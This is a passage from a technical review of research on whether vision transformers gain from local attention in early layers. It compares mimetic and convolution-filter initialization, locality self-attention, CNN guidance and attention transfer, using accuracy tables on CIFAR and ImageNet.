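| Training | Model | Usual start | Mimetic start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 passes | Tiny | 86.07 | 90.78 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 passes | Small | 84.40 | 92.17 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 passes | Tiny | 60.94 | 67.33 | 6.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 100 passes | Tiny | 45.24 | 50.87 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, 150 passes, ResNet-style recipe | Tiny | 67.80 | 71.92 | 4.1 |
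| ImageNet-1k, 300 passes, DeiT recipe | Tiny | 72.08 | 72.65 | 0.6 |

The gain on ImageNet nearly disappears with DeiT's training recipe. This fits the locality explanation, since DeiT's lower layers learn to attend locally anyway, but it fits an optimisation explanation just as well, because longer training should reduce the benefit of any good starting point.

The results on CIFAR-10 subsets are harder to explain by locality. Trockman and Kolter expected the gain to grow with fewer training images, as ConViT's had, but it didn't.

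They also tried adding locality directly. Putting a convolution matrix inside the softmax, so that attention could favour nearby patches, gave 87.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 88.1 percent of plain attention. Putting the matrix outside the softmax, where its entries could also be negative, raised accuracy to 89.9 percent, but forcing those entries to be positive lowered it to 75 percent. A preference for nearby patches was therefore not enough in this model, which seems to have needed a way to subtract neighbouring patches from one another, as an edge detector does.

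The negative diagonal of the value–output product may let a head subtract the average of a patch's neighbourhood from the patch, leaving the difference between the patch and its surroundings. Making the diagonal positive instead reduced performance by 1.7 points.

Only the query and key matrices set the attention pattern, so it matters how much of the gain comes from them alone. According to the paper's ablation table, they raise accuracy from 87.4 to 89.2 percent on their own, the value and output matrices alone add nothing, and all four together reach 91.4 percent. The accompanying text reverses this and describes the value and output matrices as mattering more. In both versions, the full gain requires both pairs of matrices, so the attention pattern can't be the whole explanation.

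Trockman and Kolter suggest another mechanism that has little to do with images. When every layer averages broadly over all patches, the patch vectors can become nearly identical, which makes a deep network hard to train. Attention close to the identity prevents this. Trockman and Kolter published pictures of averaged attention maps but no attention distances, so it is unclear how local the heads were after training.

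### Starting heads as convolution filters

Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, chose a starting pattern much closer to a convolution. They initialized each head as an offset head, using an impulse filter that copies the patch at one fixed offset, such as the patch to the left.

The idea came from convolutional networks whose spatial filters stay random throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a network called ConvMixer scored 91.8 percent with trained 3 by 3 filters, 90.7 with frozen random ones and 90.7 with frozen impulse filters. With filters that all averaged over the block, it scored only 81.7. Zheng and colleagues explain this with a condition on the number of channels *D*:

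$$D \geq k f^2$$

Here *f* is the filter width and *k* is now the number of independent features in the layer's input. A 3 by 3 filter has nine entries, so nine independent filters can be combined into any other 3 by 3 filter. If each of the nine acts on at least *k* channels, the filters can stay fixed and only the weights that mix channels need training. Identical averaging filters fail because no combination of them produces a directional filter.

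In a ViT, let *H* be the attention matrix that an impulse filter requires, with a single 1 in each row. The method searches for query and key matrices that reproduce it from the position embeddings alone:

$$\min_{W_Q,\,W_K}\; \frac{1}{N^2}\left\lVert H - \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde{P}\,W_Q W_K^\top \tilde{P}^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

$\tilde{P}$ is the matrix of normalised sinusoidal position embeddings, *N* is the number of patches and $D_h$ is the width of a head. The search runs for 10,000 steps, takes about five seconds and uses no images. Training then proceeds as usual, and the heads can move away from their starting pattern.

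The accuracies below are percentages on CIFAR-100. Every model has the same sinusoidal embeddings and averages its final patch vectors instead of using a class token.

| Model | Usual start | Mimetic | 3 × 3 filters | 5 × 5 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 3 heads | 66.50 | 70.40 | 68.81 | 70.46 |
| Tiny, 8 heads | 66.48 | 69.93 | 70.79 | 70.86 |
| Small, 6 heads | 66.81 | 73.86 | 75.97 | 73.49 |
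| Small, 16 heads | 67.25 | 72.72 | 75.40 | 74.27 |

On ImageNet-1k, the Tiny model gained at most 1.0 point over the usual initialization and only 0.3 over another common random initialization, so the benefit was again smaller on a larger dataset.

This is a cleaner test than mimetic initialisation because it leaves the value matrices alone. Zheng and colleagues also ran something close to a control for locality, repeating the search with random vectors in place of the position embeddings. The resulting matrices fit these artificial inputs, which had no connection to where a patch lies in a real image. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.4 to 86.4 percent, so the gain depends on tying the attention pattern to real positions, not just on having structured query and key matrices.

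The random vectors don't separate the effect of nearness from that of any other fixed spatial pattern, though. A further test could initialize each head to attend several patches away, with the same sharpness. If distant offsets worked as well as adjacent ones, the benefit would come from having a fixed spatial pattern rather than from locality.

The comparison with mimetic initialisation may help show which kind of local head is useful. In mimetic heads, each patch attends most strongly to itself, while in the filter heads it attends to particular neighbours. Small models initialised with 3 by 3 filters were 2.1 to 2.7 points more accurate than those with mimetic initialisation, as one would expect if the network needed information from neighbouring patches. In the three-head Tiny model, mimetic initialisation did better than the 3 by 3 filters, but three heads can cover only three of the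 nine offsets. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the factorisation in the mimetic method becomes less accurate as heads get narrower, which could account for part of the difference in the larger models.

Their published attention maps show a clear convolutional pattern that becomes blurrier in deeper layers. But these maps illustrate the initialisation, and there are no attention distances to show whether the heads stayed local during training. D'Ascoli and colleagues did track distances in ConViT, and found that heads that began as soft convolutions became less local in every gated layer.

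*Making Transformers Logical* (2026) instead adds the same impulse filters as masks to the attention scores before the softmax. This supplies the pattern directly, without a search for suitable query and key matrices.

### Sharper attention and added convolution

An intervention can have locality in its name without making attention shorter. Lee and colleagues call their change locality self-attention. It combines the masked diagonal, which stops a patch from attending to itself, with a learned temperature τ:

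$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\tau)}{\sum_{m \neq i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\tau)} \quad (j \neq i), \qquad A_{ii} = 0$$

Ordinary attention fixes τ at $\sqrt{D_h}$. A lower value makes large scores stand out more and concentrates the attention on fewer patches. During training, the average temperature settled below the usual value. Lee and colleagues compared the parts of their method on the small ViT described earlier, with these accuracies in percent:

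| Version | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 73.81 | 57.07 |
| Learned temperature | 74.35 | 57.95 |
| Learned temperature and masked diagonal | 74.87 | 58.50 |
| Shifted patches | 76.29 | 60.67 |
| All three changes | 76.92 | 61.07 |

Fixing the temperature at half its usual value gave 74.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, as good as learning it, while quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 71.6 percent. Sharper attention therefore helps a little, but it need not be local, because neither temperature nor masking uses the distance between patches.

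By itself, the mask even increases mean attention distance, making attention less local by that measure. Suppose a head keeps half its attention on its own patch and has a mean distance of two patches. Blocking the patch's attention to itself and rescaling the rest raises the distance to four. Training could compensate for this, but Lee and colleagues measured only how far attention departs from an even spread. Their results are therefore evidence of sharper attention, but not of attention to nearer patches.

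The shifted patches helped more than twice as much as the changes to attention. Before dividing the image into patches, the model makes four copies, each shifted diagonally by half a patch, and stacks them with the original. Each patch vector then contains pixels from an area twice as wide and twice as high as the patch. This supplies local information before the first attention layer, much as the convolutional front end of Xiao and colleagues does, so the network can benefit from it without any local heads.

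The same difficulty applies to hybrids that have convolutions throughout. *MSCViT* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) starts from the 2021 finding about missing local heads. Its network begins with convolutions and replaces position embeddings with a small convolutional module. In each block, some channels pass through convolutions while the rest go through attention, and groups of heads attend to patches merged at different scales. The network reaches 84.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 14 million parameters and no pretraining.

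For comparison, Li, Yu and colleagues report 79.0 percent for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, though the training recipes may differ. MSCViT is good evidence that mixing convolution and attention works on small datasets. We can't learn much from it about missing local heads, because the convolutions do the local processing whatever the heads learn. A fair test would compare the network's accuracy and attention distances with and without each convolutional part.

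### Guidance from a small convolutional network

In the locality guidance of Li, Yu and colleagues, the attention formula and architecture stay the same, and a convolutional network influences training only. The helper is a ResNet-56 with 0.86 million parameters, trained on the same dataset at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. Its three stages supply target features for layers 1, 6 and 12 of the transformer. A learned matrix translates the transformer's features into the same number of channels, and the loss is

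$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \beta \sum_{s=1}^{3} \frac{1}{H_s W_s}\,\lVert F_s^{\mathrm{ViT}} - F_s^{\mathrm{CNN}} \rVert^2$$

$H_s$ and $W_s$ are the height and width of the feature grids, and β sets the weight of the imitation. The learned translation leaves the transformer some freedom in how it represents features. After training, the ResNet is no longer needed.

Li, Yu and colleagues found direct support for the premise when they compared a transformer pretrained on ImageNet with one trained without pretraining. The early layers of the pretrained model attended locally, while all the layers of the other model attended globally. Guidance shortened attention in all six architectures they tested, and it is the only intervention discussed so far with attention distances measured before and after. On a set of flower photographs with 2,040 training images, DeiT-Ti improved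 from 50.1 to 68.5 percent, a larger gain than its 13 points on CIFAR-100. On 4,021 medical images, it gained 2.2 points.

Yet the early features brought only a small part of the improvement. The team varied which ResNet stages the transformer imitated and in which layers, again with DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-100:

| ResNet stages imitated | Transformer layers | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1 |
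| First two | 1 and 6 | 67.4 |
| First two | 1 and 9 | 68.0 |
| All three | 1, 2 and 3 | 70.6 |
| All three | 1, 6 and 12 | 77.3 |

Imitating the first two stages added at most 2.9 points. Including the final stage, whose features are closest to the classification decision, added far more. If the main benefit were an early preference for nearby patches, imitating the first stages should have helped more. Imitating them might still be necessary for the final stage to help, since the team doesn't report a version that imitates the final stage alone.

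DeiT-Ti also improved when it learned only from the ResNet's predicted classes, as in DeiT's distillation, and not from its internal features. Its accuracy rose to 73.3 percent, and this increase was almost two thirds of the gain from full guidance. Local attention may still have contributed, because distillation from a convolutional network also shortened attention distances in the experiment by d'Ascoli and colleagues. But the result doesn't show whether attention became local and improved the features, or whether better features made local attention useful. The attention distances are averaged over all heads and layers, so they don't show when or where the change began either.

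### Transferring only the attention

A pretrained ViT can supply its attention patterns to a new model without also supplying its features. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used as their teacher a Large ViT pretrained on ImageNet-1k with masked autoencoding. They trained a new Large ViT, the student, to classify the same images.

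In attention copy, the teacher processes every image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights in all 24 layers. The student learns everything else from scratch, including its value matrices and the small networks that process each patch. In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention, and an extra loss penalises differences from the teacher's, so the student can work without the teacher after training.

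Without transfer, the student reached 83.0 percent on ImageNet. Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights gave 85.7 percent, so pretraining added 2.7 points. Copying only the attention gave 85.1 percent, preserving 78 percent of that gain, and distillation preserved all of it. The next table gives accuracies in percent for other teachers and tasks, along with the share of the pretraining gain preserved, which was calculated for this report.

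| Teacher and task | No transfer | Attention copied | Attention distilled | All weights fine-tuned | Share, copied | Share, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE Base, ImageNet | 82.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.6 | none | 82% |
| MAE Huge, ImageNet | 83.0 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 79% | 85% |
| MoCo v3 Large, ImageNet | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | none | 30% |
| FLIP Large, ImageNet | 83.0 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 82% | 70% |
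| MAE Large, iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 79.9 | 48% | 63% |

FLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs. Copying from MoCo v3 or from the Base model gave lower accuracy than no transfer, although the paper describes transfer as working for every pretraining method. Transfer preserved less of the gain when the new images differed from the pretraining images. With a Large teacher pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, copying added only 0.1 points on ImageNet.

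Still, this is strong evidence that attention patterns can affect accuracy by themselves. Measured by CKA, the student's features were about as different from the fine-tuned teacher's as those of a model trained from scratch, so the student did not simply recreate its teacher. When the teacher was a ViT with random weights, whose attention is nearly uniform in every layer, copying its attention lowered accuracy by about ten points, to 72.7 percent.

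The layers where copying attention helped most fit the hypothesis about early heads less well. Copying it in the last layers generally helped more than copying it in the first, and copying only the last 15 of the 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit. The student could evidently learn suitable attention for its first nine layers by itself.

This student may never have lacked local heads. It scored 83.0 percent when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, far above the original L/16's 76.5 percent, because its training recipe was better. The experiment therefore shows only that early attention is not the bottleneck in a well-trained Large model, and it might have been one in the large ImageNet-only models of 2021.

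The transferred maps also contain much more than distances, since they change with every image and can indicate which patches belong to the same object. Li, Tian and colleagues didn't measure how much of the benefit came from locality, but one could easily test this with their method by averaging each head's map over many images and copying the result. This would keep the head's preference for certain positions and remove what is specific to one image.

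### When transferred attention fails

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of models. Seven families improved a standard student. The other four, including DINOv2 and CLIP, left it up to 5.1 points worse than a student trained from scratch.

The team traced the failures to differences in architecture. DINOv2, for instance, rescales the output of each layer with learned factors that a standard ViT doesn't have. Adding the missing parts to the student, with random starting values, turned the loss into a gain for all four families. Without transferred attention, the same parts lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

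In the three families that Qin and colleagues examined in this way, the failed student matched its teacher's attention almost perfectly in the early layers but differed sharply from it in the last three. Early attention from a strong pretrained model was therefore not enough to make the student accurate, however local that attention was.

Even in a model family where transfer works, the attention weights provide less of the benefit of pretraining than the MLPs, the small networks applied to each patch separately. Qin and colleagues gave a new model either the attention weights or the MLP weights of a pretrained DeiT-S, then trained the whole model. Accuracy was 66.0 percent with neither, 71.7 percent with the attention weights and 77.7 percent with the MLP weights. Trockman and Kolter extended their approach to MLPs in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026).

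Attention transfer could also test the 2021 suggestion. The teacher would be an L/16 with early local heads, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the student would be an L/16 trained on ImageNet-1k with the original recipe. Distilling attention from only the teacher's two lowest layers would give the student the local heads it otherwise lacks. In the 2020 study, the gap between the two pretraining sets was 8.6 points, and the share of it that the student recovered would show how much early attention matters in that model. Repeating the run with attention from two middle layers would test whether any useful attention pattern helps as much as a local one.
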